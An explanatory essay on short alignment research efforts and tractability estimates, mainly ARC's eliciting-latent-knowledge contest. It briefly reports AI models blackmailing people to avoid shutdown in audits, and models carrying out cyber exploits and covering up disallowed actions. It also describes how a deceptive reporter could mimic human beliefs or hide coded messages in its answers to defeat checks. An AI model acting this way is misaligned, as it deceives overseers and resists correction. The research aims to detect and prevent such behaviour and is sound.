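# Short exploratory efforts that changed estimates of whether an alignment problem can be solved

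## How can a short effort show whether an alignment problem can be solved?

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems do what their developers and users intend. Most current work is about language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. A language model is a neural network, a very large arrangement of simple numerical units, that takes in text and produces more text. Developers don't write its behaviour by hand. They train it by running enormous amounts of text through the network while an automatic procedure adjusts the strengths of its connections. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) describes the result as "grown, not built". When the network processes an input, it computes a long series of intermediate numbers called activations. Anyone who runs the network can read every activation,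 but they are unlabelled.

An alignment problem is a way an AI system could fail to do what people want, for which no one yet has a dependable remedy. The best-known example concerns supervision. Developers shape a model's behaviour partly by checking its outputs and rewarding the good ones, which works while people can tell which outputs are good. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that once models do things people no longer understand, improving them becomes like raising a score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for attempts to supervise AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot judge unaided.

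Alignment problems mostly concern AI systems that do not exist yet, so researchers have had to guess how hard the problems are. Several times, a few weeks or months of work changed their guesses. In 2019 and 2020, researchers at OpenAI had people argue for opposing answers before a less knowledgeable judge, to test whether debates between AI systems could help a person supervise them. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, offered prizes for ways of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows rather than what a person would believe. In the autumn of 2023, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere published the first results from sparse autoencoders, small networks that represent a model's activations as combinations of a few recurring patterns, many of which people could name. In December 2023, a team at OpenAI trained strong models on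 the flawed answers of weaker ones and found that the strong models outperformed the weaker ones, which they called weak-to-strong generalization.

### Why difficulty is hard to judge in advance

Tractability is how much progress a given amount of further work is likely to make on a problem. In *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (2017), the careers organisation 80,000 Hours measured it as the percentage of a problem one would expect to solve by doubling the resources that go into it. Doubling the resources might remove 10 to 100 percent of the damage if progress is easy, or one percent if progress is slow.

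The percentage is hard to find. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt (2014) contrasts giving a laptop to every child, which is hard but whose cost a planner could estimate fairly well, with building an economical fusion reactor or settling an old conjecture in number theory, where people do not know the difficulty even to within a factor of ten. A research question needs answering only once, so there are often no similar finished tasks to compare it with. Splitting it into parts may not help much either, because if nearly all of the difficulty is in one part, progress on the others matters little.

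His simplest model treats a problem as having a threshold D: less work than D achieves nothing, and D units of work solve it. Suppose all that anyone knows is that D lies between x and y, with every doubling in that range equally likely to contain it. The chance of success by the time total work reaches z is then

log(z/x) / log(y/x).

If a problem needs somewhere between 1 and 10,000 researcher-months, an effort of three researcher-months has about a 12 percent chance of solving it. If the effort fails, the probability that the problem needs more than 100 researcher-months rises from 50 percent to about 57 percent. So we learn very little from failure alone when the effort was small compared with the range of plausible difficulties.

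So if short efforts do change minds, it must usually be because people learn something besides the fact that they have not finished. They may find out which part of the problem is hard, or see a method do something they had thought impossible. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that people can often see enough of a problem to know that a solution is not close, which the basic model ignores. The model also assumes that the problem can be solved with enough resources, and for some alignment problems that is part of the dispute. The following sections use "exploratory effort" to mean a brief attempt that uses few resources and is made to learn whether people can make progress on a problem, with no expectation of solving it.

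### What "solvable" can mean

When researchers call a problem solvable or promising, they may mean that some solution exists, that a particular method works, or only that they can run useful experiments on it now. These claims are easy to confuse. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Leike, then at OpenAI, was excited to have "a real angle of attack" on alignment, something his team could iterate on, and immediately added that he thought it pretty likely to work. He had other reasons for optimism, including that judging a piece of work is often easier than producing it. But being able to iterate on a method doesn't show that it will work, because a team can iterate for years on one that never will.

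His 2026 essay separates the claims more clearly and gives cases where they diverge. Leike writes that researchers can now measure progress in scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization, as well as the alignment of released models. They do the latter with automated audits, in which one AI system tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third grades the result. The methods have worked on the audits, where some fairly simple additions to the training data reduced one family of bad behaviour, which had included blackmailing people to avoid a shutdown, to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. His group could also run experiments on "hard fuzzy tasks", where there is no clear-cut way to check an answer, but it made little progress despite spending a good part of 2025 on them, and it does not really know why.

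Even the success on audits had limits. By December of the same year, Claude and other AI systems had carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and had tried to cover up disallowed actions, according to Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models. His *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) gives such incidents as one reason the team changed its plans.

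Whether any solution exists for systems much more capable than people is a separate question. Leike hopes nobody has to answer it directly. In his view, researchers need only build a model that they can trust and that is as good as they are at alignment research; if people could have found a solution, so can the model. This argument depends heavily on whether people could have found one. Another Anthropic researcher, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, likewise judged most current language models to be pretty well aligned without concluding that the problem was solved. Even if a solution exists, it may go unused. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks safe AI is possible but that companies will not build it without regulation, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026).

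### What a month's trial is worth

Trying to run a useful experiment shows almost immediately whether one is possible, but working out what the result implies about the method takes some arithmetic.

Suppose a method has a 0.3 probability of working, and a team tries it for a month. If the method works, the probability that the month's results look promising is only 0.6, because early attempts are clumsy and good ideas often disappoint at first. If it doesn't work, the results will still look promising with probability 0.2. Out of 100 such methods, 30 work, and 18 of those look promising after a month. The other 70 don't work, but 14 of them look promising too. Of the 32 promising methods, 18 work, so a promising month raises the estimate from 0.3 to about 0.56. Of the 68 that look poor, 12 work, so a poor month lowers the estimate to about 0.18.

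Those are large changes for one month, but they depend heavily on the 0.2 chance that a method that will ultimately fail still gives a good early result. If that chance were 0.5, 35 of the 70 failures would look promising alongside the same 18 successes, and a good result would raise the estimate only to about 0.34, barely above where the team started. A demonstration can look equally impressive in both cases, and people who admire it may never have asked how easily a bad method could have produced it.

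Two people can accept every number in a study and still come away with very different estimates, as a current dispute shows. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, argued that individual neurons in neural networks are far easier to read than the field had believed. In 2023 he had managed to interpret 1.7 percent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that, working with modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons have just one main meaning. One OpenAI employee thought that people might remember this as a major moment in scientific history. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called it "not a significant update to the big picture". According to *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (IBTimes UK, 2026),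 he objects that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. With a loose enough definition, a tangled network would pass the test as well, so passing would be weaker evidence that networks are easy to read.

A short effort on one method changes the estimate for that method more than the estimate that the problem can be solved at all. If five independent methods each had a 0.3 chance of working, the probability that at least one works would be about 0.83. If a month of poor results lowered one method's chance to 0.18, that probability would fall only to about 0.80. Assuming independence is optimistic, though. If the month exposes an obstacle that all five methods share, the estimates for all of them fall, and a short effort that fails can then be much more informative than one that succeeds.

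### How to tell that a field's estimate moved

Researchers seldom write down a probability both before and after a trial. When they do give numbers, these are often about something broader than a single problem. Transformer reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming that alignment research makes no further progress. That estimate combines the behaviour of current models with everything else that affects the risk of extinction, so the change doesn't show how tractable any one alignment problem is. More often, researchers give no number. Ryan Greenblatt of the non-profit Redwood Research told Transformer that basic scalable oversight methods had worked better than he expected, which shows the direction of his change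 but not its size.

Changing what one works on takes more commitment than writing down an opinion, but it can be harder to interpret as evidence. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he thought that current strategies would be enough and that more speculative work was pointless. The same month, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up ambitious reverse-engineering of networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move towards problems where it can check its progress against experiments. These two decisions are not evidence for the same opinion. A group may also leave a question it still thinks answerable because other work is more urgent. Lindsey says one reason his team changed its plans is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning,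 which makes inspecting their activations more urgent.

Money and hiring have a similar weakness as evidence. According to Astral Codex Ten, tens of millions of dollars flowed into interpretability after the 2023 results, before the disappointments of 2024 and 2025. That is decent evidence that funders had become more hopeful, but not that they had good reason to be. Late in 2026, Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, but this may not even show that it had become more hopeful. Mathur (2026), in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company was trying to meet a higher standard before training its next model. An organisation might do that because the work had become easier or because it had become more frightening.

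Surveys should give a wider view, and a few come close to the question. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that about 125 alignment researchers generally did not believe current research was on track to solve alignment. They were most excited about interpretability and evaluations (tests of what models can and will do), and least excited about theory. Berg and colleagues suspect that people favour these areas because progress there is tangible and easy to measure. If so, the ratings partly reflect where experiments are possible rather than which methods will succeed. In *What is the alignment community thinking*, a 2026 poll by the research group Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, 84 percent of the forum users who voted agreed that deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools, while a panel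 of 14 researchers was split. The panel leaned heavily towards people who work on animal welfare and extreme suffering, and the poll had no question about tractability.

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable advances in an area. The experts separately rated how far solving the area's core challenges would reduce the risk of severe harm. Three of the survey's 105 areas correspond fairly closely to the episodes above. None is called weak-to-strong generalization.

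| Area | Importance | Tractability | People rating tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 8 |
| Debate | 4.10 | 3.50 | 10 |
| Feature and circuit analysis (the nearest to sparse autoencoders) | 3.43 | 3.17 | 6 |

A 3 means "neutral" and a 4 means "agree", so the average expert was lukewarm about what $10 million would achieve in any of the three areas. For eliciting latent knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the work probably needs a larger, longer programme. Feature and circuit analysis drew the second-widest disagreement of any area analysed, which its average doesn't show. A related area, testing whether interpretability methods are reliable and putting them to use, scored 4.0 on tractability, with some of the closest agreement in the survey.

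These groups are very small. Only 53 of the 515 people invited took part, and they rated areas in which they claimed expertise, which may well be areas they had already chosen to work in. They answered between December 2024 and March 2025, after all four episodes, and O'Brien and colleagues know of no earlier survey that ranked technical areas in this way, so there are no earlier answers to compare with theirs. Most of the evidence about whose estimates changed, and by how much, therefore comes from the people who ran each effort and from a few groups that published their reasons for taking up the work or abandoning it.

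## What did the prize round on eliciting latent knowledge try, and how did the proposals fail?

In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published a long report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), a problem it had been unable to solve. Within a few weeks it offered money for ideas.

### A diamond, a camera and a screen

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem with an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. The vault has too many sensors and moving defences for people to operate by hand, so its owners train an AI system to do it. The system's core is a predictor, a model that takes the vault's camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and generates a video of what the camera would show next. People rate such videos, another model learns to predict their ratings, and the system searches for actions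 whose predicted video would rate highly.

That is fine as long as the camera shows what is really in the room. But a sequence of actions might end with a screen in front of the camera showing a picture of the diamond, while a robber takes the real one. The predicted video would look perfect, so the people rating it would approve. Extra cameras would make the trick harder, but Christiano and colleagues would rather not rely on them, partly because the owners might have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own system.

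The predictor must have taken the screen into account, though, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show once the screen was up. So its activations contain latent knowledge, which here is information about the screen that the video doesn't reveal. To get at it, Christiano and colleagues add a second component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's activations and answers questions in ordinary language. The owners could ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and, if the answer was no, reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked.

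### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious way to train a reporter is on questions people can answer. A weak AI could run the vault first, doing only things people can follow, and people could write down the right answer for each video. Training would adjust the reporter until its answers matched theirs. The owners would then have to hope that it kept answering correctly once a stronger AI ran the vault in ways they could no longer follow.

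At least two very different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator uses the predictor's activations to work out what has happened to the diamond, and puts that into human terms. Suppose the predictor stores what is at each point in space, whereas a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The direct translator searches the points for the diamond, then works out which of those places it is in. The human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, and answers with what a person who saw them would conclude.

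People answer all the training questions correctly, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same score. If people mislabelled one video in a thousand, the human simulator would score higher than the direct translator, because it would copy the mistake while the direct translator gave the right answer. Otherwise, the two reporters behave differently only when a plan would fool a person, and nobody can write reliable training answers for those plans because they would fool the person writing the answers too.

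### Builder and breaker

ARC studies the problem on paper, as a game with two roles. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker describes a possible world in which that training would produce a bad reporter, including how the predictor works internally and how people answer questions. The builder may reply that such a world is impossible, or that training would still find the direct translator. If the reply fails, the builder has to make a new proposal.

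The breaker can describe an unlikely world, but the failure in it must be flagrant. The question must be about something concrete, such as whether the diamond is in the room, the answer must be plainly wrong, and the model must have had what it needed to answer correctly. Christiano and colleagues leave borderline cases aside. They also require that the builder's method for training an honest system take only a little more computation than training the same system without any concern for honesty.

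They have two main reasons for demanding that a method work even in the worst case. First, a method that works on systems of roughly human ability may stop working soon after systems pass that level, and researchers might have little warning and little time to find another. Second, the rule makes research faster, because they can try many ideas on paper in the time it would take to build and test one.

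However, a counterexample gives very little evidence about what will happen in practice, because a proposal that has one could still work on every AI system anyone ever builds. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, a post on several early suggestions, claims only that the failures it describes are possible, and doesn't estimate how likely they are.

### When the predictor has no word for "diamond"

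Christiano and colleagues play several rounds of the game in their report, and in the first few they try to get better training answers. One person could operate the vault, try to fool another, and then label the result. If the camera's software has 100 weaknesses and the operator uses the ninth, a reporter that copies a casual observer will sometimes miss it. A reporter that copies an observer who checks all 100 will get the answer right, but it will still miss a trick that depends on physics nobody knows.

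AI assistants might teach people the missing physics, but training them could take too much compute. A network that only predicts how a protein folds may need far less than one that can also explain why. If compute for the assistants is limited, the predictor could still use facts that people don't have.

The last attempt is to search directly for the change in people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions, and have them adopt it. People might then have all the information the predictor has, but the picture that is best for prediction may not include diamonds. It could describe only atoms, for example. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of things and categories that a person or system uses to describe the world. They think a clean mismatch between atoms and everyday objects is not very likely. They worry more about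 messy mismatches, and point out that large language models already contain many computations that nobody can recognize.

The direct translator can be more complex and slower than the human simulator when the predictor models the world differently from people. Christiano and colleagues' most exact example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The people in the example see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. They think in terms of objects that drift or flicker, while the predictor tracks every cell. To detect an object, the direct translator has to contain the exact pattern of cells that makes it up, and the length of this description grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human simulator needs only the people's rules about how objects behave, which Christiano and colleagues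 expect to grow more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the human simulator can be both simpler and faster.

This makes the problem hard to solve with penalties. A developer who can't tell the two reporters apart by their answers can still penalize something about how a reporter works, hoping the penalty will be larger for the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues try five such penalties and find a possible way around each.

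| What the developer penalizes | Why the human simulator might pay more | How it could avoid paying more |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It must contain a whole model of how people think | The predictor's picture of the world is so large that translating it is even more complicated |
| Computing time | It must reason through what a person would conclude, while the direct translator can reuse the predictor's work | The human reasoning is easy, and translation means consulting much of a huge model |
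| Relying on the last stages of the predictor's work | It needs the finished video, which comes last | A robber tampers with the camera before it is clear whether he will steal, so the predictor can tell what people will believe before it can tell what will happen |
| Working with many different predictors | It needs only the video, which any predictor provides | It checks that it has the expected predictor and otherwise answers nonsense, which is easy if the predictor has a short description |
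| Inconsistent answers across situations | It treats each video separately | It works out which checks people can make, and passes those |

They are less sure of some of these counterexamples. They cannot rule out a set of training questions hard enough to make the human simulator slower than the direct translator, and they call their argument about consistency far from watertight.

For the contest, the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* lists nine features of a world in which ELK seems especially hard. A new strategy had to work in a world with all nine, or come with an argument that some of them were impossible or could not occur together. Six of the features concern the predictor's and the human's pictures of the world. For instance, the breaker can make the mismatch between them as severe as they like, and the predictor's picture can be vastly larger than the human's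 yet have a short description, as a few physical laws can describe an enormous simulation.

The other three are about tampering. Some tampering looks innocent to people, can't be exposed by any later action, and need not resemble any tampering that people would notice. People had hoped otherwise in suggestions they made to ARC before the contest, and ARC afterwards rewarded four of those suggestions with $1,000 to $5,000 each.

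One of those hopes was that another AI could design an experiment to expose a tampered camera. The Alignment Research Center replied that this AI might produce the evidence by tampering with the room itself. The owners could try to get around this by trusting only short experiments, if exposing old tampering takes fewer steps than tampering from scratch. But suppose that 10N + 100 steps of tampering take N steps to undo. Exposing 200 steps of tampering then takes 10 steps, but exposing 2,100 takes 200, while an AI could tamper with an untouched room from scratch in little more than 100. The owners would then judge the room with the most tampering to be the safest.

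### The contest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran the contest until 15 February 2022. To win $5,000, a strategy had to handle every counterexample ARC had described so far, so that ARC would need a new one to defeat it. The strategy did not have to solve the problem, and it could still win if ARC defeated it the same day. ARC offered $50,000 for a proposal that it had not considered before and that either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break. It planned to pay amounts in between for promising ideas it already knew, and for proposals that came with a new counterexample or clarified part of the problem. When ARC posted a counterexample in the comments on the announcement, later entries had to handle that one as well.

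ARC made the rules generous partly because it wanted more people to understand the problem well enough to start working on it. It invited "dumb" questions and offered to comment on rough outlines. It also warned contestants about a tactic that breaks many strategies. Whatever quantity a developer trains a model to maximize, the breaker can describe a model that chooses its answers to maximize that quantity, whether or not the answers are true.

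The Alignment Research Center (ARC) began by judging the entries that arrived before 14 January. Its *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports 30 distinct proposals from 25 people and $70,000 in prizes. The largest prize, $20,000, went to Sam Marks. Holden Karnofsky would have won $15,000 but could not receive it because he was on ARC's board.

The round received 197 proposals. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, 32 won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and another 24 received honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. So about one proposal in six got past the list of known counterexamples. The 32 prizes averaged about $7,800, fairly close to the minimum, and nobody won $50,000.

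These figures are rough evidence about the quality of the ideas. ARC set the problem, wrote the counterexamples and judged the entries. It acknowledges that it made many fuzzy judgment calls, that its standards differed slightly between the two halves of the contest, and that interesting ideas often failed to meet the condition for a prize. The lack of a $50,000 winner is probably more informative than the number of $5,000 winners. Several entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered.

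### Rewarding answers that carry information

ARC sorted about 90 percent of the entries into families by the counterexamples that defeated them. One family starts from two rooms in which the camera will show the same video. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a hacked camera hides a theft. The human simulator works from the video, so it gives the same answers for both rooms, while the direct translator gives different ones. Some entrants therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers are more sensitive to changes in the predictor's activations, or harder to predict.

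A bad reporter can earn this reward by answering at random. It works out what a person would think after seeing the video, for example that there is an 80 percent chance the diamond is there. It then uses the predictor's activations as a random seed and answers yes in about 80 percent of such cases. Its answers now differ between rooms with identical videos, but the differences have nothing to do with the diamond. Choosing at random adds very little computation, so if the human simulator needed much less computation than the direct translator, this version will also need less. ARC had already listed this counterexample, and gave the best of these proposals honourable mentions.

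Random answers are of little use, so some entrants proposed rewarding the reporter for useful ones. They suggested training a second AI to use the reporter's answers for some task, most often guessing the predictor's activations, and basing the reporter's reward on how well the second AI does. If the second AI has limited computing power, it can't easily use scrambled answers, whereas a plain description of what is in the room should help it a great deal. The Alignment Research Center credits 16 people or teams with this idea, more than for all the other winning families of proposals combined.

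The simplest way for a reporter to defeat this proposal is to hide messages in its answers. It can choose words that carry a code as well as a meaning. It can also use questions to which people don't know the answer, because nobody will notice if it answers those arbitrarily. Such a code can carry more information than the truth. If the honest answer to a question is no nine times out of ten, it carries about 0.47 bits of information on average, where one bit is the amount in a fair coin toss. A reporter that ignores the question and uses yes and no as code can send a full bit.

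ARC thinks such channels are practically always available, so a proposal they could defeat earned an honourable mention at most. Better versions removed the freedom to choose words, for instance by allowing only a few possible answers. They also required the answers to be consistent with each other, so that a reporter couldn't make up each one separately.

To defeat these proposals, ARC had to assume that some details of the world remain undetermined even after all the checks. Events on the far side of the moon don't affect anything in the vault, so a reporter could describe them in any way and put the message in that description. A developer could ban questions about the moon, but a room where somebody may have tampered with the camera also has many undetermined details. The video doesn't even settle whether there was any tampering, so the reporter could use its answer to that question as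 part of the code. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption about the world, and gave prizes to the proposals it couldn't defeat otherwise.

### Relying on small changes

The Alignment Research Center credits only Marks, who won the largest first-round prize, with the idea of requiring a reporter to be continuous. For example, a robber might make a series of attempts to put up his screen, taking one second the first time and half as long on each later attempt. The camera catches the first nine attempts, but on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames. Very little changes between the ninth attempt and the tenth, and the direct translator's answers hardly change either. The human simulator's answer jumps from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is there", because a person watching the tenth video would see nothing wrong. A developer could therefore penalize a reporter for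 giving very different answers in pairs of cases where the predictor's activations are very close.

This penalty works only if similar activations represent similar worlds. A predictor might instead store its information about the room as a set of sentences, where adding the word "not" can change the description from a safe diamond to a stolen one. The direct translator's answers would then vary more than the human simulator's, and the penalty would fall on the wrong reporter.

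Training the predictor to store things more smoothly would not remove sudden changes, because the world itself contains them. A slightly faster ball may clear an obstacle that would have stopped a slower one, and a few seconds later it is in a very different place. ARC had not found a definition of continuity that reliably favoured the direct translator.

Other entrants hoped to reach a powerful predictor gradually. Derek Shiller, Oam Patel, and Beth Barnes with Nate Thomas won prizes for proposals of this kind. The developer starts with a predictor so simple that direct translation is the easiest way to answer questions about it, and trains a reporter for it. The developer then repeatedly makes the predictor slightly more capable and adjusts the reporter to match. At each step, the penalty applies to the change in the reporter, not to its total complexity. Switching from direct translation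 to human simulation would always take some minimum amount of change, so if the steps are small enough, adjusting the honest reporter should always incur a smaller penalty. ARC notes that many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because doing so takes only small updates.

Its counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second way of predicting. In the Game of Life, a predictor might begin by calculating each cell and later begin to track gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid. It could introduce the new method gradually, taking 99 percent of each prediction from the cells and one percent from the gliders, then 98 and two. The direct translator doesn't change as smoothly as the predictor, because an honest reporter needs a complete second translator as soon as some knowledge is in terms of gliders, however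 little weight the new method has. If that translator is complicated, adding a human simulator for the new part is simpler. The resulting reporter would be honest about whatever the predictor represents in the old way and tell people what they would expect to hear about the rest.

Perhaps the predictor would need its own way of converting between cells and gliders, and the reporter could reuse it. ARC answered that the predictor might gain more by improving the new method until it replaced the old one. That is possible, but the argument doesn't show that it usually happens.

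### The remaining families

The other winning ideas tried to separate the reporters by the information they use. Some entrants wanted to penalize a reporter for depending on too many of the predictor's activations, but predicting what a person will believe may take only a few activations even when working out what is true takes many. Others proposed compressing the predictor's state so that it could still be used to answer questions but wouldn't reveal what a person would see. The Alignment Research Center replied that the most efficient compression might involve imitating a person's beliefs, though it wasn't sure that anyone could compute such a compression. It conceded that the proposal did seem to make a bad reporter's job harder.

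Abram Demski proposed altering the predictor's state just enough to change one of the reporter's answers, rerunning the prediction, and asking people whether the other answers still made sense together. A bad reporter could check one spot in the predictor for signs of such a change, and give answers that matched the expected consequences whenever it found them.

Another proposal let the predictor hand part of its work to an AI that reasons in human terms, which was meant to make the predictor benefit from describing the situation truthfully. In ARC's counterexample, the predictor describes a fictional computer in the corner of the room that is running whatever calculation the predictor needs and whose output seems vital to what happens next. The other AI would then do that calculation, so the predictor would benefit from a false description.

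The list of prizes had no section for some ideas, including training in realistic simulations where the truth is known, hiding parts of the input, choosing reporters that agree with one another, and giving people AI assistants or more sensors. ARC could use counterexamples it already had against several of these.

Nearly all the families of proposals face the same difficulty, which is that imitating a person may be much easier than translating the predictor's representation of the world. Their failures are therefore far from independent. If advanced predictors turn out to represent the world much as people do, translation could be easy and many of the failed strategies might work.

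### Disputed counterexamples

Readers challenged some of ARC's arguments in the comments on the results. One dispute was about a family of proposals that received honourable mentions, which looked for signs that a reporter contains a model of human thinking, for example by testing whether another AI can use the reporter's activations to predict what people will do. ARC had answered that a human simulator could be scrambled until nobody could find the model inside it. A commenter objected that strong scrambling takes an absurd amount of computation, and cited an estimate of 10²⁷ years of computing to scramble a circuit that multiplies two-bit numbers. ARC replied that scrambling should multiply the computation needed by a fixed factor, while the breaker may assume that the direct translator needs more computation than the human simulator by any factor. The commenter accepted that this was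 enough under the contest's rules, but still expected that people could find the hidden model in practice.

In another exchange, an entrant argued that ARC had no counterexample to his or her proposal at all. The proposal reversed the usual direction of training. Instead of a reporter that goes from activations to answers, the developer trains a generator that takes a question Q and an answer A, and gives the probability of each set of activations z that the predictor might have. To answer a new question, the system tries every possible answer and picks the one that best explains the activations it actually finds, using Bayes' rule:

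P(A | Q, z) ∝ P(A | Q) × P(z | Q, A).

The developer also penalizes complexity. The entrant hoped that the simplest generator would map "there is a diamond on the pedestal" directly to the activations for a diamond on a pedestal. A generator based on human simulation would have to do more work, accounting for every world in which a person would give that answer, including worlds with a screen in front of the camera.

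ARC had grouped the proposal with strategies that reward usefulness to another AI, which it had defeated with hidden messages. The entrant pointed out that hidden messages would not help here, because the generator scores best when its probabilities match how often each set of activations occurs. Putting a code into those probabilities could only lower its score. ARC replied that it might have misunderstood the proposal and asked for details. After further discussion, it agreed that the entrant's preferred version looked more promising than the ones that hidden messages can defeat.

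It then suggested a different counterexample, in which the generator produces its picture of the world piece by piece, beginning with the camera. In training, the people's answers are always right, so the generator would normally treat "the diamond is there" as true. But once it had produced a camera that somebody had secretly tampered with, it might treat this as a case in which people are wrong and go on to produce an empty pedestal. The answer "the diamond is there" would then fit the activations for a successful theft quite well, and the system could give that answer when the diamond was gone.

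The entrant replied that the generator would gain nothing in training from behaving like this, but later withdrew the reply. ARC thought the new counterexample would probably work, but said it needed more thought and was not yet a formal description. Christiano and colleagues had compared their informal counterexamples to informal mathematical proofs, whose details could be filled in if necessary. Here ARC had judged a proposal using a counterexample that didn't apply to it, and had not yet filled in the details of the replacement.

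## Did the prize round make the problem look more or less solvable?

In the comments on the contest results, a reader asked the Alignment Research Center (ARC) whether it thought that nobody could solve the problem, that it was making rapid progress, or that it could get around the difficulty by asking for less. Mark Xu of ARC, a co-author of the original report, chose rapid progress. After about nine months of work, he thought ARC had mostly ruled out an easy solution based on a simple trick, but had not hit anything like a core obstruction. He put the chance of a full solution that works even in the worst case at "maybe 1/3rd".

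ARC had published no earlier number, so nobody can say whether this estimate had gone up or down, or by how much. It should have fallen when the easy solutions were ruled out and risen a little after nine months without a fundamental obstacle. The contest took up only about six weeks of that time, and Xu didn't say in his reply that the entries had changed his mind.

Xu also thought ARC was on track to meet its report's forecast that it would make significant progress within a year, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem was hard. Because understanding the difficulty would count as progress, the forecast could come true even if the problem came to look much less solvable.

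He added that ARC was unlikely to relax its requirements until it found a fundamental reason why no method could meet them. Another commenter called this a mistake that rules out the most promising directions. Training data alone never determine which of many possible models a developer gets, so a solution has to rely on some structure that real models share. A method that must work for every conceivable model can't rely on such structure. ARC concedes much of this in describing its methodology, which it says may completely miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models.

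If the commenter was right, the chance that some method will work in practice could be far higher than Xu's estimate of one third. The contest couldn't have corrected that estimate, because the judges would have rejected an entry that relied on a feature of real networks if they could imagine a network without that feature.

### What the entries added

The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC, which also wrote that it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. This convergence may mean that there are only a few natural ideas for solving the problem, and that ARC had already found nearly all of them.

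How well the contest supports this depends on how hard the missing ideas are to find. If one proposal in 50 would contain a certain idea, the chance that none of the 197 proposals contains it is 0.98¹⁹⁷, or about 2 percent, so the contest is good evidence that ARC had not overlooked anything that easy to find. If only one proposal in 1,000 would contain the idea, that chance is about 82 percent, so the contest is only weak evidence that no such idea exists. An idea that ARC had missed for nine months is more likely to be one of the rare ones.

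This calculation also assumes that people thought of their ideas independently, but they were responding to the same report, which described the SmartVault, the two reporters and ARC's own attempts, and most had only a few weeks. The report's influence may explain some of the convergence.

The entries do not seem to have changed ARC's direction much. By November 2022, ARC was working almost entirely on an approach it had already named as its top candidate in the original report.

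### Looking for the normal reason

That approach is to ask why a model's predictions look the way they do. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* starts from cases in which nobody has tampered with the cameras. ARC would look for an explanation of how the predictor's internal workings so often lead it to predict a picture of a diamond in those cases. If the predictor simulates physics, the explanation might be that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swapped the diamond for a fake between two frames, the video would look the same but the explanation would no longer apply. A detector could flag the case without anyone having to train a reporter to answer questions.

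The diamond may look safe for several normal reasons, and the developers may not know which are good. Suppose that it looks safe in 95 percent of the training cases because nobody tried to steal it, in 4.9 percent because a lock stopped a thief, and in 0.1 percent because of tampering that nobody noticed. The developers believe only that bad reasons account for less than 1 percent of the cases. So they treat any set of reasons that explains at least 99 percent of the cases as possibly the full set of good ones, and flag a new case if any such set doesn't explain it. The detector flags tampering because the first two reasons explain 99.9 percent of the training cases. It doesn't flag a case where a lock stopped a thief, because no set reaches 99 percent without that reason.

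But if the lock had stopped thieves in only 0.5 percent of the training cases, the other reasons would cover 99.5 percent, and the detector would flag the lock as well, treating a new and clever defence of the diamond like a theft. ARC had an idea for telling such defences from thefts by looking for the point where the causes of two different sensor readings meet, but mostly set it aside until it knew what its explanations would look like.

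ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of an explanation, and it thought there was a good chance that finding explanations would be impossible by any plan. So about a year after the original report, it had neither a solution nor a clear account of why the problem was hard. It had divided the problem into parts and identified the part that worried it most, which is a fairly modest version of the progress it had forecast.

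### From explanations to averages

ARC's hope that explanations exist comes from a belief, common among mathematicians, that striking patterns have reasons. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* gives the example of the digits of pi. If 11 percent of them were 3s instead of the expected 10 percent, there should be an explanation that makes this unsurprising, even if nobody could prove the pattern. ARC wants explanations of this kind for what neural networks do, written in a formal language for an algorithm to use. People would not need to understand them.

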